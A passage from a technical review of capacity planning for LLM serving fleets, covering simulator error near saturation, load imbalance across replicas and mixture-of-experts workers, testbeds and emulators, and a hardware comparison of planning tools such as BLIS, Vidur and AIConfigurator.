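The clearest evidence on load comes from *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim et al., 2026), which simulates data centres in several regions. Topcu, Cim and colleagues first checked their simulator on one machine, where they sent more than 40,000 requests to three copies of Llama-3.1-8B running on A100s. They used 19 request rates, from 7% to 181% of what the copies could handle. Their simulator follows the same batching rules as the others, but it waits out each predicted step in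 real time instead of moving the clock straight to the end of the step.

| Load | Average error in time to first token |
|---|---|
| Below saturation | 3.5% |
| Around saturation | 28.5%, too high |
| Overload | 5.2% |
| All rates | 9.1% |

The single-server queueing formula shows why the error would peak in the middle of the load range. If a server can finish 10 requests a second and the simulator overestimates the time each request takes by 5%, the predicted wait is 16% too long at 5 requests a second. At 9 a second, it is twice the real wait, because the simulated server is 94.5% busy instead of 90%. At 15 a second, the queue grows without limit in both the real and simulated systems, and the predicted wait is only 15% too long. Measured errors are smaller at light load because most of the time to first token is then prefill, which the simulator estimates directly.

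This is a problem for planners, who want the highest load that still meets the latency target, because that load is often close to saturation. Feng and colleagues give an example on 16 H800s in which a simulator used optimistic estimates of operation times and memory, and the configuration it chose missed its target on the real machines. Guhathakurta and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because planners look for settings that avoid saturation. That is true for planners who leave a generous margin, but given the 28.5% figure, the margin should probably be wider than the average error implies.

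Topcu and colleagues also gave their simulator more information than a forecaster would have. They fitted its step times on the same chip and version of vLLM, replayed the real arrival times and output lengths, and sent every request to the same copy as in the real run. Someone forecasting next year's service would have to guess the traffic and routing as well. The simulated time between tokens was within 5% of the measured time on average, so the error near saturation arose despite good step times.

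### What the simulators leave out

**Network contention** is the main gap in BLIS when a model runs on several chips, because BLIS assumes that each transfer between chips gets the link's full bandwidth. Its error on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.5% on one GPU to 15.5% on two, although its error on one mixture-of-experts model fell with more GPUs. LLMServingSim 2.0 and Frontier use separate network simulators, which can represent traffic competing for a link.

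Few tests have covered **more than one machine**. Every experiment in BLIS's accuracy study used one replica of at most eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues tested up to 16 GPUs on two servers, where Frontier's average throughput error was below 4%. They then simulated clusters of 256 and 1,024 GPUs, much larger than any they had tested. A frontier model spread over a 72-chip rack falls between the 16 GPUs they tested and the 256 they simulated, and none of these studies compares its predictions with measurements from such a rack.

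BLIS and Vidur do not model **disaggregated serving**, which runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and this omission can matter. In Frontier's simulation of 256 H800s running Llama-3.3-70B, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens a second, the best shared arrangement produced 27,700 tokens a second and disaggregated serving produced 137,400. The fivefold gain is simulated, but Frontier's predictions for disaggregated serving on the 16-GPU system were within 11% of the measurements on every metric.

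BLIS also leaves out speculative decoding, which Epoch AI assumed would triple decode speed, and the compressed KV cache that Kimi K2.6 uses. Frontier models speculative decoding, and its P95 predictions were off by at most 12% in six tests. The testers fixed the share of guessed tokens the main model accepted, but on a real service that share depends on what users ask.

Long prompts are another weak point. BLIS's test workloads averaged between 550 and 1,030 input tokens per request, while GitHub Copilot's coding agent typically sends 68,000. Yao and colleagues found that KernelSight-LM's median error in time to first token was about 15%, but the worst 1% of requests were off by 81% or more, and the worst cases were prompts of 19,000 to 23,000 tokens. An agent request whose cache was lost would need several times as much prefill as any request in that test.

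**Software updates** can make a simulator out of date even if its step times are right. Agrawal, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Revati* that Vidur could reproduce vLLM's original scheduler in about 150 lines of code. The control software in today's serving systems has tens of thousands of lines, and developers made more than 2,800 changes to vLLM in the first half of 2025 alone. A simulator may also need different scheduling rules for each engine. By default, vLLM mixes prefill and decode in one batch and SGLang doesn't, so simulating one engine with the other's scheduler gives the wrong delays.

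The accuracy figures above come from different versions of vLLM. Topcu and colleagues used version 0.6.3, Feng and colleagues 0.10.2, and Guhathakurta and colleagues 0.15.1. The 6.7% figure applies to version 0.15.1, but Guhathakurta and colleagues were running 0.22.1 by the time they deployed the configurations that BLIS had recommended.

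## When load is spread unevenly across machines

Most quick estimates of a fleet's capacity multiply the number of replicas by what one replica can serve. This assumes that every replica carries the same load, and in practice some carry more than others. The usual measure of the difference is the max-to-mean ratio, which is the load on the busiest replica divided by the average load. If the ratio stays the same as traffic grows, the busiest replica saturates when the fleet reaches

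usable share of capacity = 1 ÷ max-to-mean ratio

Ten replicas that can each serve 100 requests a second have a nominal capacity of 1,000. If the busiest replica carries 1.3 times the mean load, it reaches 100 requests a second when the average replica is at 77. The fleet can therefore take about 770 requests a second before a queue starts to build up at the busiest replica. With the same imbalance, serving 1,000 would take 13 replicas.

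Latency gets worse well before that point. At 70% average utilisation, the busiest replica is at 91%, and by the single-server queueing formula its requests wait 10 service times on average, compared with 2.3 with even load. That replica handles 13% of all requests, so it largely determines the P99 for the whole service.

Whether load is uneven depends on what counts as load and the period over which it is measured. Replicas that are balanced on average over an hour can be badly unbalanced from one second to the next, and a replica with twice as many requests doesn't necessarily have twice as much work.

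### Late load reports

The periodic load reports that routers rely on are always somewhat out of date. One reason, according to *RouteBalance* (2026), is that vLLM updates its load figures only after it finishes a step.

Suppose 100 requests a second arrive at ten replicas, load reports refresh once a second, and the router always picks the replica with the lowest reported load. All 100 requests in the first second go to one replica, ten times its fair share. Its latency rises, but it keeps receiving requests until the next report, when the router switches to another replica. Over a minute the replicas' totals may be nearly equal, so a per-minute average would not show the imbalance.

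One remedy is for the router to count the requests it has sent since the last report. *RouteBalance* does this, but the count is exact only because all traffic passes through that one router. With several routers, each router's count would omit the requests the others had sent.

The scheduler in *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2025) instead picks two replicas at random and sends the request to the better of the two. In the example above, the replica with the lowest reported load is in the random pair one time in five, so it receives about 20 of the 100 requests. That is twice its fair share, rather than ten times. In tests on 12 GPUs running Llama-2-7B, checking two replicas per request supported 31.6 requests a second within the latency target, compared with 31.7 when checking all 12.

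*SkyWalker* (2025) describes a router that holds requests back until some replica has room for them. This comes close to the single shared queue that the Erlang C formula assumes. A fleet where each replica has its own queue will have longer waits than the formula predicts, because a request can be stuck behind others while another replica has free slots. Simulators can also underestimate waits if they give the router perfect information about load. The simulator by Guhathakurta and colleagues avoids this by treating each refresh of the load reports as an event.

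### Reusing caches or balancing load

Sending a user's follow-up requests back to the replica that holds their cache saves prefill but concentrates load on the replicas with the heaviest users. Nixon and colleagues studied a year of traffic on a platform whose router balances cache reuse against load. It picks the few least-loaded replicas, then chooses the one likely to have the most of the prompt in its cache.

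Nixon and colleagues tracked one user's requests to one model during two separate hours. When the platform was quiet, most requests went to a single replica. When it was busy, the router spread them over many replicas, and several of these stored much the same cache. The duplicates took up memory that could have held other users' conversations.

The balance also worsened as the fleet shrank. Over two months, the request rate for a popular DeepSeek model stayed roughly level, but the number of tokens fell and the platform ran fewer replicas. The hourly max-to-mean ratio of token load drifted upward. Chance alone would lower the ratio, because the busiest of ten replicas should exceed the average by less than the busiest of a hundred. Nixon and colleagues don't establish the cause. A few heavy users may have made up more of the remaining traffic, leaving fewer small requests to even out the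 load. A ratio measured on a large fleet may therefore underestimate the imbalance on a smaller one.

Overload mainly slowed prefill. Once a replica's token rate passed a certain level, P90 time to first token rose sharply, especially for long prompts. Decode time depended mostly on the length of the reply.

Traffic determines how much load balance a router must give up to reuse caches. Nixon and colleagues replayed their trace on simulated fleets of 5 to 20 replicas. A router that always chose the replica with the most reusable cache left the imbalance at only 5% to 7%. Permanently pinning each user to one replica was orders of magnitude worse. The researchers attribute the first method's low imbalance to the many one-off requests in the trace, which could go to whichever replica was least busy.

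Agents send fewer one-off requests, and their sessions vary greatly in size. Wang and colleagues simulated two of Alibaba's coding-agent clusters with a router that ignored caches and sent each request to the replica with the fewest tokens in progress. The max-to-mean ratio of load across replicas, measured each minute, still had a median of 1.7 in one cluster and 1.5 in the other, so the 1.3 in the earlier example may be too low for agents.

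They then replayed one of the traces on 32 real replicas. Alibaba's production router, which favours cache reuse, had a ratio of 3.3, compared with 1.5 for a router that only balanced load. By the formula above, the fleet could use 30% of its capacity with the first router and 67% with the second. But the two routers had similar throughput within the latency target when replicas could also fetch caches from a large shared store.

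The formula fails here because Wang and colleagues measured load as the number of running requests, which needed different amounts of work. With the production router, replicas had 69% of the input in their own memory. With the load-only router, they had 9% and fetched most of the rest over the network. Such transfers can be slow. Nixon and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-token conversation takes up 27 GB with MiniMax-M2.5, which takes 2.7 seconds to move at 10 GB/s. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, moving the same conversation would take about 0.35 seconds.

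Without the shared store, favoring load balance over reuse was the worse choice. A research router that gave load more weight reused 45% of the input, compared with 74% for the production router. This roughly doubled the input left to prefill and cut throughput within the target from 1,437 tokens a second to 920.

Keeping each session on one replica gave a ratio of 2.2, because nobody knows at the start which sessions will grow large. Wang and colleagues' scheduler moves a session when its replica would otherwise miss the target time to first token. This lowered the ratio to 1.8 and raised peak throughput 9% above the best alternative.

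### Workers that have to wait for each other

An overloaded replica normally delays only the requests it holds. But the largest models run on groups of workers that each have their own requests and share parts of one model. DeepSeek-V3's published decode configuration has 80 workers of four GPUs each. The workers exchange data during every decode step, so each step lasts as long as the slowest worker takes. Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) report in *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* that workers on Huawei's production platform spent about 40% of execution time waiting for others.

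Giving every worker the same number of requests doesn't solve this, because the time for a decode step depends mostly on how many cached tokens the worker has to read. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Provisioning for Attention–FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads*, derive how much imbalance chance alone produces:

max-to-mean ratio ≈ 1 + (ν ÷ θ) × κ ÷ √B

Here θ and ν are the average and standard deviation of the cached tokens per request, and B is the number of requests on each worker. κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per worker, and is about 1.9 for 24 workers. With 256 requests per worker, prompts averaging 100 tokens and replies averaging 500, the ratio is about 1.11. With 16 requests per worker it would be around 1.4. Agents' long histories leave room for fewer requests on each worker, so agents are harder to balance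 than chat users.

A router that counts tokens can recover some of the loss. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) compares several routers on Huawei chips running DeepSeek-V3. With eight workers and a production trace, four standard methods (random, round-robin, the better of two random choices, and shortest queue) produced between 811 and 847 tokens a second. A router that balanced cached tokens produced 943, and one that was also given perfect information about which requests were about to finish produced 1,029.

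With four workers, the perfect-knowledge router outperformed the best standard router by 13%, and the router without predictions outperformed it by 11%. With sixteen workers, these leads grew to 35% and about 20%. Each figure comes from a single run near saturation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend fits the theory. Multiplying a four-worker result by four will overestimate what sixteen workers can do with an ordinary router.

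### Popular experts

A similar problem occurs inside mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts are spread across different GPUs, and the layer finishes only when the busiest GPU does. *CRAFT* (2026) found that the most popular expert received more than ten times the average number of tokens in some layers and about 2.5 times in others.

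Larger groups of GPUs make the imbalance worse because each GPU holds fewer experts. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, one with ten times the average load and the rest close to average. On 16 GPUs, the popular expert shares its GPU with seven others, so that GPU carries 17 units of load against a mean of 8, a ratio of 2.1. On 64 GPUs, it shares its GPU with one other expert, and the ratio is 11 to 2, or 5.5.

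In *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, Li, Wang and So (2026) found the same pattern when they recorded which experts a 128-expert model used during decode. The mean load was 42% of the maximum with 16 GPUs and 24% with 64, or max-to-mean ratios of roughly 2.4 and 4.2. Developers try to balance load across experts during training, but according to *GEM* (2026), the imbalance returns in service because users' text differs from the training data.

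Operators usually respond by copying popular experts to several GPUs. Moving the weights takes time, so they revise the placement only every few minutes, while the popular experts change at every decode step. Li and colleagues calculated that this method gets 66% to 72% of the best balance possible with the same copies. On 64 GPUs it did worse than no balancing. Even the best split at each step raised the 24% to only 29%, because each copied expert had just two copies.

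Copying experts for each batch works much better during prefill. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this over the fast links inside a rack and cut the max-to-mean load ratio from 1.3–4.0 to 1.01–1.04. Prefill throughput was 1.56 times that of the serving engine SGLang.

The two groups disagree about how much imbalance matters in decode. Li and colleagues focus on decode because each step handles few tokens, so the load averages out little across experts. Wei and colleagues argue that imbalance matters less there because the chips spend most of the time reading memory. Both can be right, since token counts may be very uneven while the time lost is modest. Li and colleagues assume that a GPU's computing time is proportional to its tokens, but reading an expert's weights takes the same time for one token as for ten. Measured gains from better balancing are also small so far. LMSYS's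 *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that a better split of tokens among copied experts raised total throughput by 0.8% to 7.3% on two servers.

A forecaster who starts from the measured throughput of a whole replica should not subtract this loss again, because the measurement already includes it. Real traffic may still differ from the test, since Wei and colleagues found that the most heavily used experts changed sharply between science, coding and mixed requests. A benchmark of one replica also can't measure the separate loss from imbalance between replicas.

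### Separate pools for short and long requests

Some operators deliberately send short requests to one pool of replicas and long requests to another. Chen and colleagues used their planning tool, inference-fleet-sim, to estimate how much this saves. In the tool, an A100 can hold 16 requests at once if each may use up to 65,536 tokens, and 256 if the limit is 4,096. A pool for short requests can therefore serve many more requests per GPU.

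Their main example is a chat workload with 100 requests a second and a 500-millisecond target for P99 time to first token. An undivided fleet needed 14 A100s. The result of splitting it depended on the threshold, the longest request that the short pool accepts:

| Threshold (tokens) | Requests in the short pool | GPUs for short requests | GPUs for long requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | — | — | — | 14 |
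| 512 | 64% | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 83% | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 95% | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 12,288 | 99.9% | 5 | 3 | 8 |

With a threshold of 512, more than a third of the requests still went to the long pool, which needed nearly as many GPUs as the undivided fleet. A threshold of 4,096 cut the fleet by 43%.

That saving is probably overstated. The tool reserves memory for the longest request allowed, but Da and Kalyvianaki explain that vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as a request grows. A real undivided A100 could hold far more than 16 ordinary chat requests, so the fleet of 14 is a weak baseline.

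It is also unclear whether eight A100s are enough. The same paper reports that an eight-A100 fleet serving the same workload has a P99 of 2.8 seconds for long requests, over five times the target. Only 1.6% of requests exceed 4,096 tokens, so the P99 over all requests could still meet the target while the longest requests far exceeded it. More A100s wouldn't help, because prefill alone takes too long. Chen and colleagues found that seven GPUs, with cheap A10Gs for short requests and H100s for long ones, cut the long-request P99 to 181 milliseconds. They say an H100 halves the prefill time, which does not explain so large a drop.

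The benefit is smaller for other traffic. Splitting saved 4% on a workload where every request fitted within 8,192 tokens, and 13% on a synthetic agent workload. A fixed split can also become unbalanced. If the share of long chat requests rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, the long pool's load would double and the short pool's would barely change. Such shifts are plausible because prompt lengths at Alibaba varied widely within a day.

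Chen and colleagues also compared routers on the 25 H100s they had planned for agents, with two for short requests and 23 for long ones. The target was a P99 latency of one second at 20 requests a second.

| Router | P99 time to first token | Requests within one second |
|---|---|---|
| By length | 495 ms | 99.98% |
| By length, compressing slightly long prompts to fit the short pool | 534 ms | 99.94% |
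| Random | 292 ms | 100% |

Chen and colleagues explain that random routing did best because it spreads the longest requests over all 25 GPUs. But they call the result brittle, because short requests then share GPUs with long ones and could slow down if the mix changes.

There are other reasons for doubt. The paper marks the compressing router as a failure, although its P99 is well under a second and the difference between 99.98% and 99.94% is only four requests in 10,000. Random routing should behave much like Chen and colleagues' undivided fleet of 24 H100s, but that fleet missed the one-second target on the same kind of traffic, and one extra GPU can't explain the difference. Random routing also wouldn't work in a real divided fleet, because a replica set up for requests of at most 4,096 tokens can't accept a 60,000-token prompt.

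## Testbeds, and how the methods compare when checked on hardware

Formulas and simulators both depend on measurements of real machines. A testbed, which is a small deployment running the same model and software as the planned service, provides these measurements. A planner may be buying hundreds of replicas but can usually spare only a few for testing.

The simplest testbed is one replica. The planner raises the request rate until latency exceeds the target, then divides the expected traffic by the highest rate that met the target to estimate how many replicas are needed. The InferenceX runs that Epoch AI used to correct its formula for a rack are such tests. A small cluster tests the router as well. The test traffic can be synthetic or a trace from a larger service, cut down to what the testbed can handle. An emulator runs the real serving software and replaces only the chips.

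### What changes at small scale

Measurements by Nie and colleagues directly test the method of multiplying one replica's throughput by the number of replicas. One A100 running Llama-3-8B completed 3.39 requests a second. Eight behind a round-robin router, which sends requests to each GPU in turn, completed 26.7 a second, 1.4% less than eight times the single-GPU rate.

This was close to a best case. Nie and colleagues measured capacity with at least 40 requests arriving each second, so every GPU had a queue and stayed busy even if the router divided the load unevenly. The requests shared no history, so the router had no caches to consider. At 24 requests a second, or 90% of capacity, no more than 13 requests were waiting at once across the eight GPUs. Coding agents, whose sessions differ far more in size, would probably scale less neatly.

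Replicas on the same machine seem to interfere little with each other. When Topcu and colleagues ran one replica of Llama-3.1-8B instead of three, at the same load per replica, the time per output token changed by only 3.3%.

A small testbed can also make waits look too long, because it lacks the pooling gains of a large fleet. Suppose a replica has 16 slots, each request holds one for 20 seconds, and the slots are 80% busy. By the Erlang C formula, 30% of requests wait and the average wait is 1.9 seconds. If ten such replicas shared one queue, fewer than 1% of requests would wait and the average wait would be a few milliseconds. If each replica had its own queue and the router chose at random, the average wait would still be 1.9 seconds. Real fleets fall between these two cases, depending on the router.

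### Cutting a trace down to size

Suppose a testbed has a tenth of the planned fleet's capacity, and the planner has a trace from the full service. One option is to keep each request with a probability of one in ten. If the gaps between requests are independent of each other, keeping a share p of them changes the burstiness to

new CV² = p × CV² + (1 − p)

A trace with a CV of 2 then has a CV of 1.14, close to that of Poisson arrivals, and loses most of its short-range burstiness.

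Another option is to keep every request and make every gap ten times as long. This leaves the CV at 2 but makes people wait longer. Suppose the full fleet can serve 100 requests a second and 120 arrive in one second. The 20 extra requests clear in 0.2 seconds. In the stretched trace, 12 requests a second arrive at the testbed for ten seconds. The backlog is again 20 requests, but the testbed serves only 10 a second, so it needs two seconds to clear them.

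Both methods also distort caching. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request had 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones. If the planner drops nine requests in ten, each remaining request arrives with about ten steps of new text and needs roughly ten times as much prefill. Stretching the trace tenfold keeps the text intact but lengthens the pauses. If the service deletes caches after five minutes, the test would lose the cache during any pause that originally lasted more than 30 seconds.

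| How the planner cuts traffic to a tenth | CV (originally 2) | Wait after a one-second burst (originally 0.2 s) | Effect on caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one request in ten | 1.14 | 0.2 s | Far more new text per request |
| Stretch every gap tenfold | 2 | 2 s | More caches expire |
| Keep one session in ten | Closer to 1 | 0.2 s | Each session's reuse is intact |

Keeping whole sessions is usually the best of the three, but the results depend on which sessions the planner keeps. At Ant Group, 5% of sessions sent 56% of the requests. If a trace has 1,000 sessions with that mix, a one-in-ten sample will contain about five of the 50 heaviest, give or take two, and its total load will typically vary by about a quarter from one sample to the next. The planner therefore needs several samples. Cache reuse also changes. It falls because fewer conversations share each replica's copy of a common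 system prompt, but it rises on a testbed with one replica because follow-up questions never go to the wrong machine.

Network contention is the hardest thing to reproduce. If four replicas send KV caches over the same link at once, each transfer takes about four times as long as it would alone, and a testbed with one replica won't show this slowdown. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) addresses this gap for training with PrismLLM, which runs part of a job on real GPUs and imitates the rest. Its developers used two servers of eight GPUs each to test how it started up jobs of up to 8,192 simulated workers. In one run, before the real and imitated parts were calibrated to stay in step, the measured time per training step was 5.13 seconds instead of 5.7, an error of about 10%. Training repeats nearly the same step thousands of times and serving does not, so imitating a serving fleet this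 way would be harder.

### How much a repeated run varies

Results vary between runs of the same test, and a planner has to know by how much before comparing two configurations. Guhathakurta and colleagues ran some of their tests three times each on the same cluster. At 4 to 15 requests a second, the standard deviation was less than 5% of the average for median completion time and less than 6% for P90 completion time. Both rose at 16 to 40 requests a second, when queues formed.

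If one run has a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7%. A gap of less than about 14% between two configurations, each tested once, could therefore easily be chance. Running each configuration three times and comparing the averages lowers that threshold to about 8%.

Part of the variation comes from the software. Da and Kalyvianaki (2026) found in *LLM-Emu* that the amount of memory vLLM set aside for the KV cache varied between starts, enough to affect their results with a 14-billion-parameter model. They recorded the amount once and forced every later run to use it. Otherwise, a planner may credit a configuration with an improvement that came from restarting vLLM.

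### Real software on simulated chips

An emulator runs the real serving software, so its scheduling rules can't go out of date the way a simulator's copy of them can. When vLLM sends a batch to the GPU, the emulator intercepts it, estimates how long the GPU would have taken, and returns made-up tokens after that delay.

The emulator needs this delay because without it the scheduler would build different batches than it does on a real GPU. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, who built the emulator Revati, request A arrives at time zero, request B arrives 200 milliseconds later, and each needs 500 milliseconds of prefill. On a real GPU, B waits 300 milliseconds for A to finish. If the emulator returned A's result at once, B would find an idle GPU and no queue would form.

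Da and Kalyvianaki's emulator, LLM-Emu, runs inside vLLM and keeps the code that receives requests, schedules them and manages the cache, but it replaces the GPU's work with a wait in real time. To set the length of the wait for each step, it looks up steps with a similar number of tokens and running requests that were timed on a real GPU, and picks one of the recorded times. Collecting those times takes 3.5 to 4.5 hours on a GPU for each combination of model, chip and settings.

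They compared it with real runs of 2,000 requests at each of five rates. These are the errors for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on one Nvidia RTX 8000:

| Requests per second | Time to first token, Poisson arrivals | Time to first token, bursty arrivals (CV 2) | Completion time, Poisson | Completion time, bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9.8% | −6.9% | +0.3% | −0.2% |
| 4 | −6.9% | +5.0% | +0.7% | +4.8% |
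| 8 | −1.9% | −10.4% | −0.4% | −4.1% |
| 16 | +3.2% | −3.1% | +2.0% | −2.3% |
| 32 | +2.5% | −2.5% | +2.0% | −2.1% |

Errors in completion time grew under bursts but stayed below 5%, and some were no bigger than the variation between two real runs. The test conditions were favorable, though, because the recorded step times came from the same dataset and settings as the evaluation. Someone planning for next year's prompts wouldn't have that match. All the tests also used one GPU and models of at most 14 billion parameters.

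Revati saves time by moving a shared clock forward instead of waiting. Each process with a scheduled next action reports the time of that action to a central timekeeper, which moves the clock to the earliest time reported. If a GPU worker needs 50 milliseconds and the next request is due in 10, the clock moves forward 10, so the request arrives while the batch is still running. A discrete-event simulator's event loop works the same way, except that in Revati, vLLM's or SGLang's own code determines what happens next.

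In Agrawal and colleagues' measurements, GPU work took up 90% to 95% of the running time. Skipping all of it could make a run 10 to 20 times faster, and they achieved 5 to 17 times. Revati's median errors were below 5% for three models on one to four H200s. Its default step times extend the ones in the Vidur simulator, which other groups found to be badly wrong in places. Revati's better results suggest that Vidur's copy of the scheduler caused some of its errors, but Revati's developers also took new timings on their own machine, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

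Revati can emulate 128 GPUs for a user who has none, but its predictions at that size rely on estimated communication times that nobody has checked against a real cluster. An emulator removes errors in the scheduling rules, but any error in the step times remains.

Other tools replace the whole engine and keep the software around it. According to NVIDIA's *Live Simulation with Mocker*, Mocker runs the company's real router and capacity planner against simulated engines, including a simulated scheduler. llm-d, an open-source platform for serving language models across many machines, offers a similar simulated engine that runs on ordinary processors. These tools can test, for example, whether the system adds replicas when traffic rises. They are less useful for predicting latency, because latency depends mostly on the engine, which is simulated.

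### Four tools plan the same deployment

Guhathakurta and colleagues went beyond testing the accuracy of BLIS, Vidur, AIConfigurator and the closed-form estimator LLM-Optimizer, and built what each tool recommended. The target for Llama-2-70B was an average time to first token of at most 300 milliseconds, on no more than eight H100s. Requests arrived at a constant 5 a second and averaged 566 input and 247 output tokens.

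Each tool searched the configurations it could represent, from 7 for LLM-Optimizer to 420 for BLIS. Guhathakurta and colleagues then deployed each tool's top two choices, sent 5,000 requests to each deployment over about 17 minutes, and counted how many finished within half an hour.

| Tool | Replicas × GPUs each | Total GPUs | Batch limit per replica | Predicted average TTFT | Measured average TTFT | Requests finished |
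|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIS | 1 × 4 | 4 | 64 | 46 ms | 96 ms | 100% |
| BLIS | 1 × 4 | 4 | 256 | 46 ms | 112 ms | 100% |
| Vidur | 2 × 4 | 8 | 64 | 188 ms | 74 ms | 100% |
| Vidur | 2 × 4 | 8 | 256 | 190 ms | 124 ms | 100% |
| AIConfigurator | 2 × 2 | 4 | 20 | 188 ms | 732 ms | 100% |
| AIConfigurator | 3 × 2 | 6 | 20 | 188 ms | 132 ms | 100% |
| LLM-Optimizer | 1 × 2 | 2 | 4 | 284 ms | 454 s | 12% |
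| LLM-Optimizer | 1 × 4 | 4 | 8 | 284 ms | 464 s | 48% |

BLIS found the cheapest deployment that met the target. Vidur's recommendations worked but needed twice as many GPUs and cost $25.60 an hour instead of $12.80. Guhathakurta and colleagues attribute this to Vidur's older scheduler, which ruled out a single replica of four GPUs.

LLM-Optimizer failed because of its batch limits. About 28 requests were in progress at any moment, so by Little's law, at 5 arrivals a second, each took 28 ÷ 5, or 5.6 seconds. A replica that accepts only eight at a time can finish at most 8 ÷ 5.6, or 1.4 requests a second. The other 3.6 join the queue every second, and after 1,000 seconds about 3,600 requests are waiting. The result, 48% of 5,000 requests in half an hour, is close to this ceiling at 1.3 a second. With a limit of four, the same calculation gives 0.7 a second, but the actual ceiling is lower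 because two GPUs take longer than four to serve each request.

LLM-Optimizer's prediction of 284 milliseconds is for a request that never waits. Its four-GPU deployment used the same hardware as BLIS's and differed mainly in the batch limit, which was 8 instead of 64. An operator who had taken the GPU count from LLM-Optimizer and raised the limit would have ended up with roughly the deployment BLIS recommended.

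AIConfigurator predicted 188 milliseconds for both two and three replicas, because it estimates latency at a fixed number of simultaneous requests and doesn't simulate the queue. With two replicas, the measured time was almost four times as long. Guhathakurta and colleagues attribute this to slow prefill on only two GPUs. Memory may also have contributed, because the model's weights take up about 140 GB of the two H100s' 160 GB, which leaves little space for KV caches.

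The measured times are noisier than the 5% variation in completion time suggests. Vidur's two deployments differed only in the batch limit, and neither limit should have been reached with about 14 requests on each replica, yet one averaged 74 milliseconds and the other 124. Each figure probably comes from a single run, so only the large differences in the table are safe to interpret, and the gap between BLIS's 96 and 112 milliseconds is too small.

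BLIS's developers ran the test, using one model, one type of chip, one kind of traffic and at most eight GPUs. The arrival rate was constant, so the test didn't include the bursts that cause trouble for real services. The published table gives each tool's prediction only for its own choice, so it doesn't show what BLIS would have predicted for the other tools' choices. The test is good evidence that ignoring queues leads to bad plans, but much weaker evidence that BLIS is the best tool for a large fleet.

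### Bad predictions, good decisions

BLIS made the best recommendation even though its predictions were poor. The measured times to first token were 2.1 and 2.4 times as long as it had predicted, while AIConfigurator's figure for six GPUs was off by only 42%. Prediction error, the gap between a predicted and a measured number, therefore differs from decision error, which is how much worse the result is when that gap leads to the wrong choice.

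A simulator that reports half the true latency for every option still ranks the options correctly, but an error that varies between options can change the ranking. BLIS underestimates how much chips slow each other down when they share links, so it may make replicas spread over more chips look better than they are. It ranked one replica of four GPUs above two replicas of two, and tests on hardware confirmed that ranking, but it could have ranked them wrongly if their true performance had been closer.

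Checking whether a configuration meets a latency target requires accurate absolute predictions, whereas ranking configurations requires only the right order. BLIS predicted that 373 of its 420 configurations would meet a 300-millisecond target. If its predictions are typically half the real latency, a configuration predicted to take 200 milliseconds would actually take about 400 and miss the target. Its top recommendations passed because their predicted latency, 46 milliseconds, was far below the target. A planner using any simulator can guard against such errors by first measuring one or two configurations, then dividing the target by the ratio of measured to predicted latency.

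### Policies designed in simulation

Guhathakurta and colleagues also used BLIS to design scheduling rules, which requires only that the simulator rank the candidates correctly. An AI agent proposed rules, tested them in BLIS and revised them. Its ten rounds took about 75 minutes, including 7.5 minutes for more than 60 simulations.

The first rule decides which requests to turn away under load. Operators mark some traffic as critical and the rest as expendable. The default rule in llm-d accepts everything until the cluster is nearly full and then rejects all expendable requests, by which time long queues have already slowed the critical ones. The agent's rule rejects each expendable request with probability

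min(300 × s⁵, 1)

where s measures how full the cluster is, from 0 to 1, using the queue or the KV cache, whichever is fuller. The rule rejects about 1% of expendable requests at s = 0.12, 29% at 0.25 and all of them from 0.32.

In simulation, this rule cut the average time to first token for critical requests by 17% to 37%. On four H100s with code-completion traffic, 70% of it expendable, it cut that time by 74%. With chat traffic that was only 20% expendable, it made almost no difference. The simulated and real workloads differed by design, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the rule that did better in simulation also did better on hardware. But it also rejected an extra 6.8% of requests and lowered throughput by 14%.

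The second rule accepts every request but releases the less important ones more slowly as the cluster fills up. Guhathakurta and colleagues tested it on two H100s at 11 combinations of traffic type and request rate. The median completion time fell by 22% to 48% in four, changed by 6% or less in five, and rose by about 30% in two. Both increases were for reasoning requests, one at very light load and one at heavy overload. In simulation, the effect at light load had been negligible.

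The large reductions are relative to a cluster with no flow control. Compared with llm-d's router running a fixed limit, the new rule improved completion time by only 6% across the overloaded tests. The simulations, which also used a fixed limit as their baseline, had predicted cuts of 32% to 68% for critical requests. Part of the gap may arise because the hardware figure covers all requests. Even so, the second case is much weaker evidence than the first that simulated gains carry over to hardware. llm-d's developers added both rules to the project as options.

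### Judging whether a simulator's flaw matters

Every simulator leaves something out, so its users have to decide whether the omission affects the choice they are making. Software agents now make some of these choices, as in the BLIS policy work. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thirteen language models judge whether an omission matters.

The judgement is hard because the same simulator flaw can lead to the wrong choice for one request and not for another. In an invented example, a request can finish decoding in 5 seconds on the machine that did its prefill, or move to an idle machine, which takes 4 seconds plus the time to transfer the KV cache. Four transfers share one network connection, but the simulator gives each its own, so it predicts transfers four times faster than they really are. For a short document, it predicts a transfer of 0.1 seconds when the real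 one takes 0.4. Moving is still faster, at 4.4 seconds in total. For a document eight times as long, it predicts 0.8 seconds when the real transfer takes 3.2. The simulator still recommends moving, with a predicted total of 4.8 seconds, but moving really takes 7.2.

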